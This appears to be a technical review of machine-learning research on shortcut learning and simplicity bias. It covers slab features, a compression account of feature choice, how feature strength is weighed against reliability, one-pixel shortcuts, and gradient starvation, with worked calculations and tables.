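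The first update shows how this can happen. A hidden unit's weight on feature *i* changes in proportion to the average of *yxᵢ* over the examples that activate the unit, where *y* is the label and *xᵢ* the feature's value. For the linear feature, *yxᵢ* is always 1. For the slab, it is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 equally often for positive ones, so its average over all examples is zero. The noise inputs largely determine which examples activate a unit at the start, so the average over those examples is nearly the same. The weight on the linear feature therefore grows immediately, while the weight on the slab barely changes.

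This explanation doesn't depend on the number of cuts, because all the slab blocks are symmetrical around zero and the same cancellation happens in each. It can account for networks preferring a linear feature to a slab, but not for their preferring a 5-slab to 7-slabs, because neither of those has the linear feature's initial advantage. The experiments provide evidence that fewer cuts help in that comparison, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

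Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theory to a broader range of data. The features may have almost any distribution, provided that they are independent of each other within each class. Exactly one feature, the linear one, must separate the classes with a single threshold, and the others must together be enough to classify the data perfectly. The researchers proved that if training converges, an infinitely wide network with a standard form of random starting weights ends up depending only on the linear feature, however many others there are.

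Their theorem also explains how a network can maximise a margin and still use only one feature. Shah and colleagues expected a network with a large margin to use all the features, because an input would then have to move further before the answer changed. The network in the later theorem maximises a different margin, which is its output on the hardest example for a given total size of weights. Under the theorem's conditions, using the linear feature alone makes this margin largest. One condition is that the classes are at least 2 apart on the linear feature and at most 1 apart on the others. The linear feature therefore has a stronger signal as well as being simpler, so the theorem can't separate the effect of signal strength from that of simplicity.

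Morwani and colleagues also define simplicity bias in a way that doesn't require a list of features in advance. Under their definition, a network *f* is biased if it depends on only a few directions in its input, even though another network could do well using only the rest. If *P* keeps those few directions and *P*⊥ keeps everything else, then *f*(*Px* + *P*⊥*x*′) ≈ *f*(*x*) for any two inputs *x* and *x*′, so replacing everything in *x* outside those few directions with the matching part of *x*′ leaves the output almost unchanged.

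They tested this on photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They froze the weights of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 activations it produced for each image. They then combined the activations of two images and checked which image's label the small network gave.

| Dataset | Directions taken from the first image | Accuracy on unmixed images | Matches first image's label | Matches second image's label |
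|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

On Waterbirds, the network's answers depended almost entirely on 3 of the 2,048 directions. The 62.5% in the last column is about chance level, because most images show landbirds and so two random images often share a label. A second network trained without the directions the first had used still reached high accuracy, so the first had left useful information unused.

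These results extend the evidence beyond artificial data, but they don't show what the few directions represent. On Waterbirds, the directions could reflect the bird, the background or both. The results also describe a network after training, so we can't use them to predict which feature it will adopt. And because the ResNet-50 was pretrained, it may already have encoded a complicated property of the pixels along a single direction.

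### Paying for complexity with data

None of these results say how much more reliable a complex feature must be before a network will use it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the answer depends on the amount of training data. They treat learning as a way of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the inputs. The description has two parts:

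total cost = bits to describe the rule + bits to encode the labels given the rule

A rule that predicts the labels well shortens the second part, but a complex rule lengthens the first. The rule is described only once, whereas the description of the labels grows with every example. A simple rule should therefore be preferred when there are few examples, and a more accurate one when there are many.

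Suppose a shortcut rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the core rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. If a rule is right with probability *q*, encoding a label takes an average of −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits, which is 0.469 bits per example for the shortcut and 0.081 for the core rule.

| Training examples | Total cost of the shortcut (bits) | Total cost of the core rule (bits) |
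|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 + 469 = 519 | 2,000 + 81 = 2,081 |
| 5,000 | 50 + 2,345 = 2,395 | 2,000 + 405 = 2,405 |
| 10,000 | 50 + 4,690 = 4,740 | 2,000 + 810 = 2,810 |

The core rule takes 1,950 more bits to describe but saves 0.388 bits per example, so it takes fewer bits in total after 1,950 / 0.388 ≈ 5,000 examples. If the shortcut were right 95% of the time instead, its labels would take 0.286 bits each, and the core rule would take fewer bits in total only after about 9,500 examples.

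Now suppose that both rules are always right. Encoding the labels then takes no bits, so the total stays at 50 bits for the shortcut and 2,000 for the core rule, however many examples there are. The shortcut also keeps the smaller total whenever the two rules are equally accurate, because the labels then take the same number of bits under either rule. This matches what Shah and colleagues found when all their features were perfectly predictive. It also means that collecting more data can't move a network away from a perfect shortcut unless the new data include examples on which the shortcut fails.

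### Testing the compression account

To apply this account to a real network, researchers need to know how many bits each rule requires. Marty and colleagues estimate this from how quickly a network learns the feature. They shuffle every other feature so that only one predicts the label, then train new networks on larger and larger sets of examples. Each network predicts the labels of the next batch. The estimate is the total number of extra bits these networks need to encode those labels, compared with a network that has finished learning. A rule therefore requires few bits if a network can learn its feature from a few examples.

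This brings the account close to the claim that networks prefer features they learn quickly, but it isn't circular, because Marty and colleagues measure each feature on its own and then predict what happens when the features compete. How hard a feature is to compute also depends on the network being trained, so two architectures could in principle switch features at different amounts of data.

The experiments tested the predictions on handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or not. In the first test, the digit always indicated the right answer and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied more on colour when trained on few examples and more on the digit when trained on many.

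In the second test, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time because some labels had been changed at random. The images came from two equally common groups, and the colours had opposite meanings in each. Colour was therefore useless by itself, but a watermark at the edge of each image showed which group it came from. Colour and watermark together always predicted the label, although a network had to learn 100 watermark patterns to use them. With a moderate number of examples, the networks relied on the digit. With more examples, they switched to the watermarks and became less robust, because the watermarks would fail on images from a new source.

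Marty and colleagues repeated the tests with features of different reliability and complexity, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed numbers of examples at which the networks switched features. However, the networks changed gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts a sudden switch because each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. All the networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because making the predictions requires training so many of them. We can't conclude from these results whether a convolutional network or a transformer would switch at the predicted point.

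The effect of data size extends beyond digits. In experiments with parity features, which generalise XOR, *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found that both fully connected networks and small transformers learned to use the better of two features when they had at least 80,000 examples.

### Can compression explain the 7-slab result?

The networks that used the 95% linear feature are harder to explain. They had enough data to learn the 7-slabs, which were always right, so it may seem that they should have switched to those.

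The compression account doesn't imply this, because a slab saves far fewer bits when the linear feature is present. Without the linear feature, the alternative to learning a slab is to guess, which takes 1 bit per label. With it, only the 10% of examples with values between −0.1 and 0.1 are uncertain. Their labels take 1 bit each and the others take none, so a slab saves an average of only 0.1 bits per example. If a slab rule needs 10,000 more bits than the alternative, it is worth learning after 10,000 examples without the linear feature and after 100,000 with it. Enough data to learn a feature in isolation may therefore not be enough for a network to prefer it.

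With 40,000 examples, a 7-slab would save 4,000 bits in total. The account fits the result if the network needs more than about 4,000 extra bits to learn a 7-slab. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how many extra bits it needs, but they could have tested the account by repeating the experiment with several hundred thousand examples. If the networks still ignored the slabs when the saving exceeded the measured number of extra bits, the account would be wrong for this case.

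A person could describe the slab rule in far fewer bits. The description needs 50 numbers for the slab's direction in the rotated data and six more for the cuts, which comes to 560 bits at 10 bits each. Using the rule would save that many bits after about 5,600 examples, so an ideal compressor would have chosen a slab. The compression account can be right about these networks only if a rule with a short description can still be hard for a network to learn. In that case, the length of the shortest description would be a poor predictor of which feature a network adopts.

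The account also doesn't explain why a network would memorise the labels of the uninformative examples instead of stopping at 95%. Memorising these labels takes about as many bits as listing them, so it saves nothing overall. The account compares finished rules and leaves out the steps by which gradient descent reaches them. Perhaps the slabs were not too complex, and the networks learned the linear feature first and then had too little remaining error to learn anything else. The final accuracies are compatible with either explanation.

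### How far slabs and paired images resemble natural features

Shah and colleagues conjecture that their results have wider relevance, but slabs differ from most natural features in a way that probably makes the bias look stronger. A slab gives a network very little to start from because its average value is the same in both classes, and for the 5-slab and 7-slab blocks Shah and colleagues also made the spread of values equal. Natural features are usually easier to learn in stages. A rough outline distinguishes some waterbirds from landbirds, and finer details distinguish more. Marty and colleagues make a similar point about digits, which a network can recognise with varying accuracy by learning anything from a few simple strokes to the full variety of handwriting. If every partial improvement reduces the network's errors, it can learn the complex feature gradually, which a slab doesn't allow.

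Results on more natural images are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network, for example, made some use of the bird as well as the background. But the background was an imperfect predictor and the network had been pretrained, so we can't attribute the difference to natural features alone.

MNIST-CIFAR is closer to real images, but it is a less exact test of simplicity. Nobody has counted the linear pieces that a classifier needs for the digits or the photographs, and Paren notes that this measure is hard to apply outside toy datasets. Other researchers count how many parameters a network needs to learn a cue. The two halves also may not have been equally predictive in practice. The networks could classify the digits almost perfectly, while GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% on the photographs. The digit was therefore more reliable as well as simpler, at least for a network that could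 learn only that much from the photographs.

The two halves differ in other ways too. The digit always appears in the same part of the image, as bright strokes on a plain black background, while the cars and trucks vary in colour, angle and surroundings. The two features never overlap in MNIST-CIFAR, whereas in Waterbirds the bird covers part of the background. The networks may have preferred the digits because a simpler boundary separates them, because their signal was stronger, or both.

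## When does a stronger signal outweigh a more reliable one?

If a feature's signal is strong enough, a network can rely on it far more than its reliability warrants. Hermann and colleagues showed this with synthetic data in which they could set each feature's reliability, strength and complexity separately, which MNIST-CIFAR doesn't allow. The effect appeared in networks with nonlinear units, while linear networks stayed close to the best possible rule.

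### Setting reliability and strength separately

Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a mean of *yμ* and a standard deviation of 1. The best guess at the label from one number alone is its sign, so a larger *μ* means higher predictivity. A *μ* of 1.282 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.036 gives 85%. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

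The network doesn't receive these numbers directly. It receives 100 inputs, which form the vector

*x* = *α*ₛ*w*ₛ*z*ₛ + *α*_c*w*_c*z*_c

where *w*ₛ and *w*_c are random directions of length 1. Hermann and colleagues call *α* the feature's amplification. It covers both making a signal larger and copying it across more inputs, because either one increases the signal's total length. Amplification adds no information about the label, since a classifier could divide by *α* and recover the original number.

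The second way to change availability is nesting, which passes the feature's part of the input through a chain of fully connected layers with random weights and tanh units. The tanh units squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. The feature is still in the data, but a network has to undo more layers of scrambling to recover it.

### Comparing a network with the best possible rule

Hermann and colleagues calculate the reliance score described earlier from a network's answers to *n* = 900 evenly spread inputs, recording each answer *ŷ* as 0 or 1:

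reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

On half of the 900 inputs, the two features point to different labels. If the network doesn't use either feature backwards, its reliance equals the share of these conflicting inputs on which it follows the shortcut minus the share on which it follows the core feature.

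When the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, the optimal classifier predicts +1 if 0.27*z*ₛ + 0.66*z*_c is above zero. It therefore follows the core feature on about 84% of the conflicting inputs and the shortcut on the other 16%, which gives a reliance of about −0.67. When both features have a predictivity of 90%, the optimal classifier weights them equally and its reliance is 0.

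### How strength, depth and nonlinearity affect the bias

The standard network in these experiments was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hermann and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples, kept the core feature's predictivity at 90%, and averaged the bias over ten runs.

When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, the networks favoured whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, the bias toward the shortcut remained even when it was less predictive than the core feature. One network had a bias of 0.53 when the shortcut had 85% predictivity and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The pattern was similar when the correlation between the features was changed to 0.4 or 0.8.

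A positive bias means that a network uses the shortcut more than the optimal rule does, but the network may still rely more on the core feature. At these settings, the optimal reliance is about −0.67, so a bias of 0.53 means that the network's own reliance was about −0.14. The network followed the shortcut on roughly 43% of the conflicting inputs, compared with 16% for the optimal rule, but it still followed the core feature slightly more often.

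With the same data, deeper networks had a larger bias. In networks with two hidden layers, ReLU or tanh units produced more bias than linear ones when the shortcut was as predictive as the other feature but amplified 32 times as much. Even a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a clear bias.

It makes sense that linear networks are less affected. If a signal is 64 times stronger, a linear network can give it 1/64 of the weight, so the rule that minimises squared error stays the same. But amplifying a feature by a factor of *α* makes its influence on the output initially grow *α*² times faster, because *α* enters once when gradient descent changes the weights and again when those weights multiply the input. With 64-fold amplification, the shortcut's influence starts growing about 4,000 times faster for the same predictivity. A linear network should still reach the optimal rule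 if training lasts long enough. A ReLU network could represent the same rule, so its bias must come from how it learns.

Hermann and colleagues tested nesting with the two features equally amplified. The networks favoured the feature scrambled by fewer tanh layers, which agrees with the results on slabs and XOR. However, the experimenters matched the amplification before the scrambling, and the tanh layers can change a signal's size, so this test may not isolate complexity perfectly.

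### From vectors to pixels

One way to amplify a feature in an image is to give it more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in 224-by-224-pixel images. The circle's colour depended on *z*ₛ and the square's on *z*_c. The square covered 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the circle covered one to five times as many.

Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. When the colours of the circle and the square both had a predictivity of 90%, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive. They suggest that this could explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

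A feature can become a shortcut even if it covers a small area. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to stop others from training useful networks on people's images without permission. They changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for every image of a class. For each class, they compared 8,192 combinations of position and colour and chose the one that changed the original images by a large and consistent amount.

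A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified only 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training and 10% expected by chance. Five other networks, including two compact vision transformers, scored between 11% and 22%.

Low accuracy on images without the pixel shows that the network learned little about the objects. To test whether it had learned the pixel instead, Wu and colleagues moved the alterations onto other training images, so that most images had a pixel from one class and an object from another. The ResNet-18 predicted the pixel's class 72.43% of the time. A network trained on ordinary images did so 9.82% of the time, which is about chance.

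They also tried less carefully chosen pixels:

| Change to each training image | ResNet-18 accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.01% |
| One pixel, with the best position and colour for the class | 15.56% |
| One pixel, with a random position and colour for the class | 50.67% (average of 10 runs) |
| One pixel, with the best position for the class but random colours | 46.22% |
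| One pixel, with a set colour for the class but varying positions | 85.34% |

Every alteration in the table has the same area, yet accuracy ranges from 16% to 85%, so area can't be a general measure of availability. In the last row, Wu and colleagues altered each image where its original colour was furthest from the new one. Even this large change made a weak shortcut when its position varied.

Amplification fits these results better than area does. It measures the length of a signal along one fixed direction in the input, however many pixels the signal covers. If a patch has a fixed colour, the length of its signal grows with the square root of its area, so a circle with four times the area has only twice the amplification. A single pixel can also have a long signal if its colour changes enough. But if the pixel's position varies, the signal no longer lies along one direction.

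Wu and colleagues' comparison with an older method, which adds faint noise to the whole image, supports this reading. The noise changes each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, and it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.58%, close to the result for a single pixel. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values, so with values from 0 to 1 the noise has a length of at most √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. A change to the three colour values of one pixel has a length of at most √3 ≈ 1.73. The two shortcuts cover very different areas but have almost the same maximum length. This evidence is only suggestive, because the patterns also differ in other ways.

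Covering a larger area can still help a shortcut when part of an image may be missing. Cutout, a training method that blanks out a random square in each image, sometimes hides a local shortcut. Copying the signal to more pixels made it harder to remove. With Cutout, accuracy on unaltered images was 61.68% after training with one altered pixel and 20.15% after training with four.

In the one-pixel experiments, the pixel always matched the training label, so they don't test whether strength can outweigh reliability. They do show how little of an image a shortcut can occupy. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 100 ImageNet classes with images of 224 by 224 pixels, where one pixel is about 0.002% of the image, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%.

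### Photographs and the problem of circularity

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks rely too heavily on shortcuts in photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds, holding the predictivity of the bird type at 99% and varying that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply on images where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. They found a similar result on CelebA, where the networks predicted whether people had labelled a face "attractive" and the other feature was whether the person was smiling.

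The conclusion that the background and the smile were more available than the core features is circular, because it infers availability from use. The gap between the network and the optimal classifier may also have another explanation. The optimal classifier works with the true bird and background labels, whereas the network had to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 photographs. If it recognised them correctly less than 99% of the time, relying more on the background was partly a reasonable response.

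The synthetic experiments avoid the circularity because Hermann and colleagues set amplification and nesting before training. They took the same approach in a further set of Waterbirds experiments by altering the photographs in advance, training at least 500 networks for each kind of change:

- They enlarged the bird, which also left fewer background pixels.
- They divided the background into a three-by-three grid and removed between one and eight squares.
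- They turned the background grey or blurred it by filtering out fine detail.
- They added two kinds of noise to the background, one independent at each pixel and one with larger, cloud-like patterns.

The networks then classified photographs in which the bird and background conflicted. They identified more birds correctly when the bird was larger, or when the background was grey, noisy, blurred or partly missing. The same changes also affected a pretrained ResNet-50 in which Hermann and colleagues trained only the last layer, although pretraining made it less dependent on the background. In maps of the most influential pixels, a network trained with large birds seemed to rely on the bird, while one trained with smaller birds mainly used the background.

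These experiments avoid the circular argument, but they don't separate strength from reliability as cleanly as the synthetic ones, where multiplying a signal by a constant leaves its information intact. Blurring a lake or removing most of it can make it hard for any observer to tell water from land, which lowers the background's effective predictivity as well as its availability. Enlarging the bird both weakens the shortcut and strengthens the core feature. Any of these changes could therefore explain why the network relies more on the bird.

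### Why nonlinear units change the result

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain why ReLU networks favour stronger features and linear networks don't. In a very wide network, this kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) stays almost fixed during training. It turns any function into a new one by averaging the function's values over the data, weighted by *k*(*x*, *x*′). An eigenfunction is a function that this averaging only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The trained network's output is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues.

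Suppose the features have amplifications *a*₁ and *a*₂ and class means ±*μ*₁ and ±*μ*₂. The centres of the two classes are then at *m* = (*a*₁*μ*₁, *a*₂*μ*₂) and −*m*. For a linear network, the only eigenfunction is

*φ*(*x*) = ⟨*m*, *x*⟩ / |*m*|²

which measures how far the input lies along the line between the two centres. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer there is a second one,

*ψ*(*x*) = |*x*| (1 + cos² *θ*) / (2|*m*|)

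where *θ* is the angle between *x* and *m*. This function has the same value for *x* and −*x*, so it can't tell the two class centres apart, but it does affect the network's output.

Hermann and colleagues measure sensitivity to a feature by rescaling its strength in the class centre and recalculating the prediction. They then compute the alignment between the old and new predictions, which is 1 if the two are the same apart from overall size. In a linear network, rescaling either feature only multiplies *φ* by a constant, so the alignment stays at 1 and the network is equally insensitive to both features. In a ReLU network, rescaling one feature changes the relative contributions of *φ* and *ψ*, so the alignment falls below 1.

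They measure how the alignment changes by taking derivatives with respect to each feature's scale. The first eight derivatives are the same for both features. In the ninth, the difference in size is

(5670 / |*m*|¹⁸) × (*a*₁*a*₂*μ*₁*μ*₂)⁸ × (*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²)

All the factors except the last are positive. The direction of the bias is therefore the sign of

(*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

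where a positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature and a negative sign means a bias towards the less available one. In either case, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*. If the features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one.

For a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% and a core feature with 90%, the class means are 1.036 and 1.282. If the core feature's amplification is 1, the formula gives these results:

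| Amplification of the shortcut | *aμ* for the shortcut | *aμ* for the core feature | Sign | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.28 | + | Core |
| 1.1 | 1.14 | 1.28 | − | Core |
| 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.28 | + | Shortcut |
| 64 | 66.3 | 1.28 | + | Shortcut |

The network switches to the shortcut when the shortcut is 1.282 / 1.036 ≈ 1.24 times as strong as the core feature. A less reliable shortcut has to be stronger still, and one with a predictivity of 60% would have to be about five times as strong as the core feature.

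### How much the formula can explain

The formula gives the direction of the bias, but the effect it predicts is too small to explain by itself why trained networks had biases as large as 0.53. If a feature's strength changes by a small fraction *ε*, the alignment falls by about *p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁴*ε*⁸/512, where *p* is that feature's share of |*m*|². This term is the same for both features, because one has a share of *p* and the other 1 − *p*, so their effects differ only in the next term, which is proportional to *ε*⁹. Even doubling the strength of one of two equally strong features changes the alignment by less than one part in a million.

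The derivation also assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, and it approximates part of the exact ReLU kernel by a quadratic, 0.265(1 + *u*)², where *u* is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. It further assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to their centre, so that an average over the data can be computed from the two centres alone.

This last assumption matters most when comparing strength and reliability. When the examples are packed tightly around two separate centres, each feature predicts the label almost perfectly. The *μ* in the formula then measures the distance between the classes, and it corresponds to a predictivity of 85% or 90% only if the examples are spread out again. The switch at 1.24 is therefore best treated as an extrapolation. It also need not occur at the same amplification as a shortcut bias of zero, because the switch is where the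 network becomes equally sensitive to the two features, whereas a bias of zero means that the network matches the optimal rule.

Hermann and colleagues checked the approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 random examples, once with the quadratic approximation and once with the exact ReLU kernel. Both fits gave the predicted pattern. But the examples had a standard deviation of 0.01, while the smallest class mean was 0.1, so both features were almost perfectly predictive. The check therefore supports the quadratic approximation more than the use of the formula for unreliable features.

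### Why linear networks can still learn shortcuts

Lim and colleagues showed that a linear network can also rely on a shortcut when most of the training examples support it. They modeled the data as clusters, which are large when the shortcut matches the label and small when it doesn't. Directions associated with large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

These directions also have more influence after training, provided that the examples within each cluster are spread out. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the size of the weight on cluster *k* is

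*π*ₖ|*μ*ₖ| / (*S* + *π*ₖ|*μ*ₖ|²)

where *π*ₖ is the cluster's share of the data, *μ*ₖ is its centre and *S* is the average variance within clusters. Take two centres of length 1, one for a cluster with 45% of the data and the other for a cluster with 5%. If *S* is 0.2, their weights are 0.69 and 0.20. If *S* is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.980, so the size of the cluster hardly matters. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small ReLU network on four clusters in a plane. The decision boundary depended on cluster size only when the clusters were wide.

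Lim and colleagues argue that Hermann and colleagues' assumption of a small spread is risky because real data vary considerably within each cluster. But the two results about linear networks are compatible. Lim and colleagues' formula gives the weights of the linear rule with the smallest average squared error, so the network relies on the shortcut because doing so minimizes that error. Hermann and colleagues' score subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut, so it isn't designed to count this kind of dependence as bias. A linear network can therefore depend heavily on a shortcut without giving it extra weight for being strong.

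### Measuring reliability and strength on real data

Researchers can set *μ* and *α* only in synthetic data, so Lim and colleagues proposed ways to estimate reliability and availability from a real dataset. They estimate reliability with predictability, their counterpart to predictivity, which measures how closely a feature's labels match the true labels. They estimate availability with kernel alignment, which was higher for shortcut labels than for true labels on Waterbirds and CelebA.

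That comparison is less informative than it sounds, because the two sets of labels are nearly identical. Lim and colleagues defined the Waterbirds shortcut label as "waterbird" only when a waterbird appears on water, which is how the trained network usually behaved. It differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land, about 1% of the training images. The CelebA shortcut label marks only blonde women as blonde, and it also differs from the true label in about 1% of cases. Since they measured availability on random samples of 500 images, each comparison depended on about five or six images. The shortcut is also less predictive by definition, because the true labels always match themselves.

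A test with handwritten digits gives clearer evidence that this measure reflects signal strength. Lim and colleagues put a patch in the corner of most images in one class and enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. The shortcut's availability rose with patch size. In another test, it also rose when the shortcut matched the true label more often. Availability and reliability are therefore not independent on this measure, whereas Hermann and colleagues could vary one while holding the other fixed.

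### Does controlling the margin remove the shortcut?

Some researchers attribute shortcuts to the margin, which is how far a network's output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. A network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can keep reducing its loss by increasing the margin, and a shortcut may be an easy way to do so. One proposed remedy, a penalty called SD, adds (*λ*/2)*f*(*x*)² to the loss for each example, where *f*(*x*) is the output and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

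Lim and colleagues proved that this penalty doesn't remove the shortcut from a linear network in their model. If the original loss is squared error, the penalty divides every weight by 1 + *λ*, which shrinks the outputs but doesn't move the decision boundary. With cross-entropy, a very large penalty pushes all the outputs towards zero, where every example has equal influence on the weights. The boundary then approaches the squared-error boundary, which still depends on the larger clusters.

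Their experiments with a pretrained ResNet-18 are consistent with this. With the penalty, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels by 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.016 on CelebA, with a spread of about 0.006 across five runs for each. Under every loss they tried, the network's test predictions also matched the shortcut labels slightly more often than the true labels, at 83% compared with 82% on Waterbirds. These gaps are small, and Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels to match the network's predictions, so their proof is stronger evidence than these experiments. The proof shows that a large margin can't be the only cause of shortcuts. But for cross-entropy it covers only the limit of a very strong penalty, so a moderate penalty might still reduce a network's reliance on the shortcut.

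## Does learning one feature first stop the network learning the other?

Learning a shortcut first can stop a network from learning the core feature if the shortcut accounts for nearly every training label. Gradient descent changes the network's weights only while its answers are wrong or uncertain, so little remains to drive learning of the core feature. Researchers call this gradient starvation. A few training examples on which the shortcut fails can be enough to prevent it. Many networks that rely on a shortcut have also learned the core feature.

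### How a strong feature holds back a weak one

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−*yf*)), where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and *f* is the network's score. The size of its gradient with respect to the score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right label. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no effect on the weights.

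Suppose every example has two inputs, 4*y* and *y*. Both predict the label perfectly, but the first is four times as strong. A linear classifier starts with both weights at zero. As described earlier, a feature's influence grows with the square of its strength, so the strong feature contributes 16 times as much to the score as the weak one.

| Total score | From the strong feature | From the weak feature | Probability of the right label from the weak feature alone | Size of the gradient |
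|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4.71 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 9.41 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.000045 |

At a total score of 5, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99.3%, but the weak feature alone would give it only 57%. The weak feature's contribution doubles when the total score reaches 10, which takes about 145 times as much training as reaching 5 at a fixed, small learning rate.

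The weak feature's own slowness to learn explains only part of the result. After the same training time on the weak feature alone, the classifier's score would have reached 2.07, for a probability of 89%. The strong feature accounts for the difference, because it shrank the gradient before the weak feature had contributed much. Squared error gives the same 16-to-1 split, since its gradient also vanishes once the output reaches its target.

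### Frequent features and rare ones

A feature can also lose out because it is rarer. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term gradient starvation for this case. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only a share *λ* also has a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify an example. If training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, then its confidence on an example with only the second feature is at most

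1 / (1 + e^(−*λ* log((1 − *δ*)/*δ*)))

If 10% of the examples have the second feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%. If 1% have it, the limit is 52%, barely better than guessing. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and assumes that the two classes activate different hidden units from the start, which is rarely true of real data.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It classified every altered test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, so it had relied on brightness. They attribute this to brightness being more frequent than features such as whiskers. But brightness is also simpler and probably stronger, and the experiment didn't vary these properties separately. They also didn't probe the network, so it may have encoded something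 about the animals without using it.

### Strength and coupling between features

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory for very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their weights. For each training example, they take the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights and multiply it by the label. These gradients form the rows of a matrix *Y*Φ, which a singular value decomposition splits into three parts:

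*Y*Φ = *USV*ᵀ

Each row of *V*ᵀ is a feature, here meaning a direction in which the weights can change. The matching singular value *s*ⱼ in *S* is the feature's strength, and column *j* of *U* shows how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response *z*ⱼ to a feature is the sum of *yf* over the examples, weighted by that column. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the response to *j* at the end of training:

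d*z*ⱼ*/d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

These features don't have to be properties a person would recognise, such as colour. The two inputs in the worked example above always change together, so they would be a single feature under this definition.

The main theorem covers two features that are almost confined to different examples. The first example consists mostly of feature 1 and the second mostly of feature 2, but each contains a small amount (*δ* or −*δ*) of the other feature. Learning the first example then also changes the score on the second, by an amount proportional to

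*δ*√(1 − *δ*²)(*s*₁² − *s*₂²)

This coupling disappears if the examples share no features (*δ* = 0) or if both features are equally strong. With strengths of 4 and 1 and a *δ* of 0.1, it equals 1.49. The second example's effect on its own score is *δ*²*s*₁² + (1 − *δ*²)*s*₂² = 1.15. So for gradients of equal size, the first example raises the second example's score more than the second example does. It does this mainly through the strong feature, so the second example's gradient shrinks before the network has learned much of the weak feature.

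Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, feature 1 starves feature 2 when feature 1 is stronger and the loss is cross-entropy with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The proof uses approximations that require weak coupling and weak decay. It shows that the network responds less to the weaker feature as the stronger one grows, but not that the network ignores the weaker feature.

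They illustrated the effect with two curved classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly, so that a line could just separate the classes, made the network use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, a different optimiser and changes to the architecture didn't restore the curved boundary.

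### Does penalising large scores help?

The theory led Pezeshki and colleagues to propose the spectral decoupling (SD) penalty described earlier. In their equations, replacing weight decay with this penalty removes the coupling between examples. The penalty can't help if no example distinguishes the features. In the worked example, it depends only on the total score, so it limits the score but leaves the 16-to-1 split unchanged.

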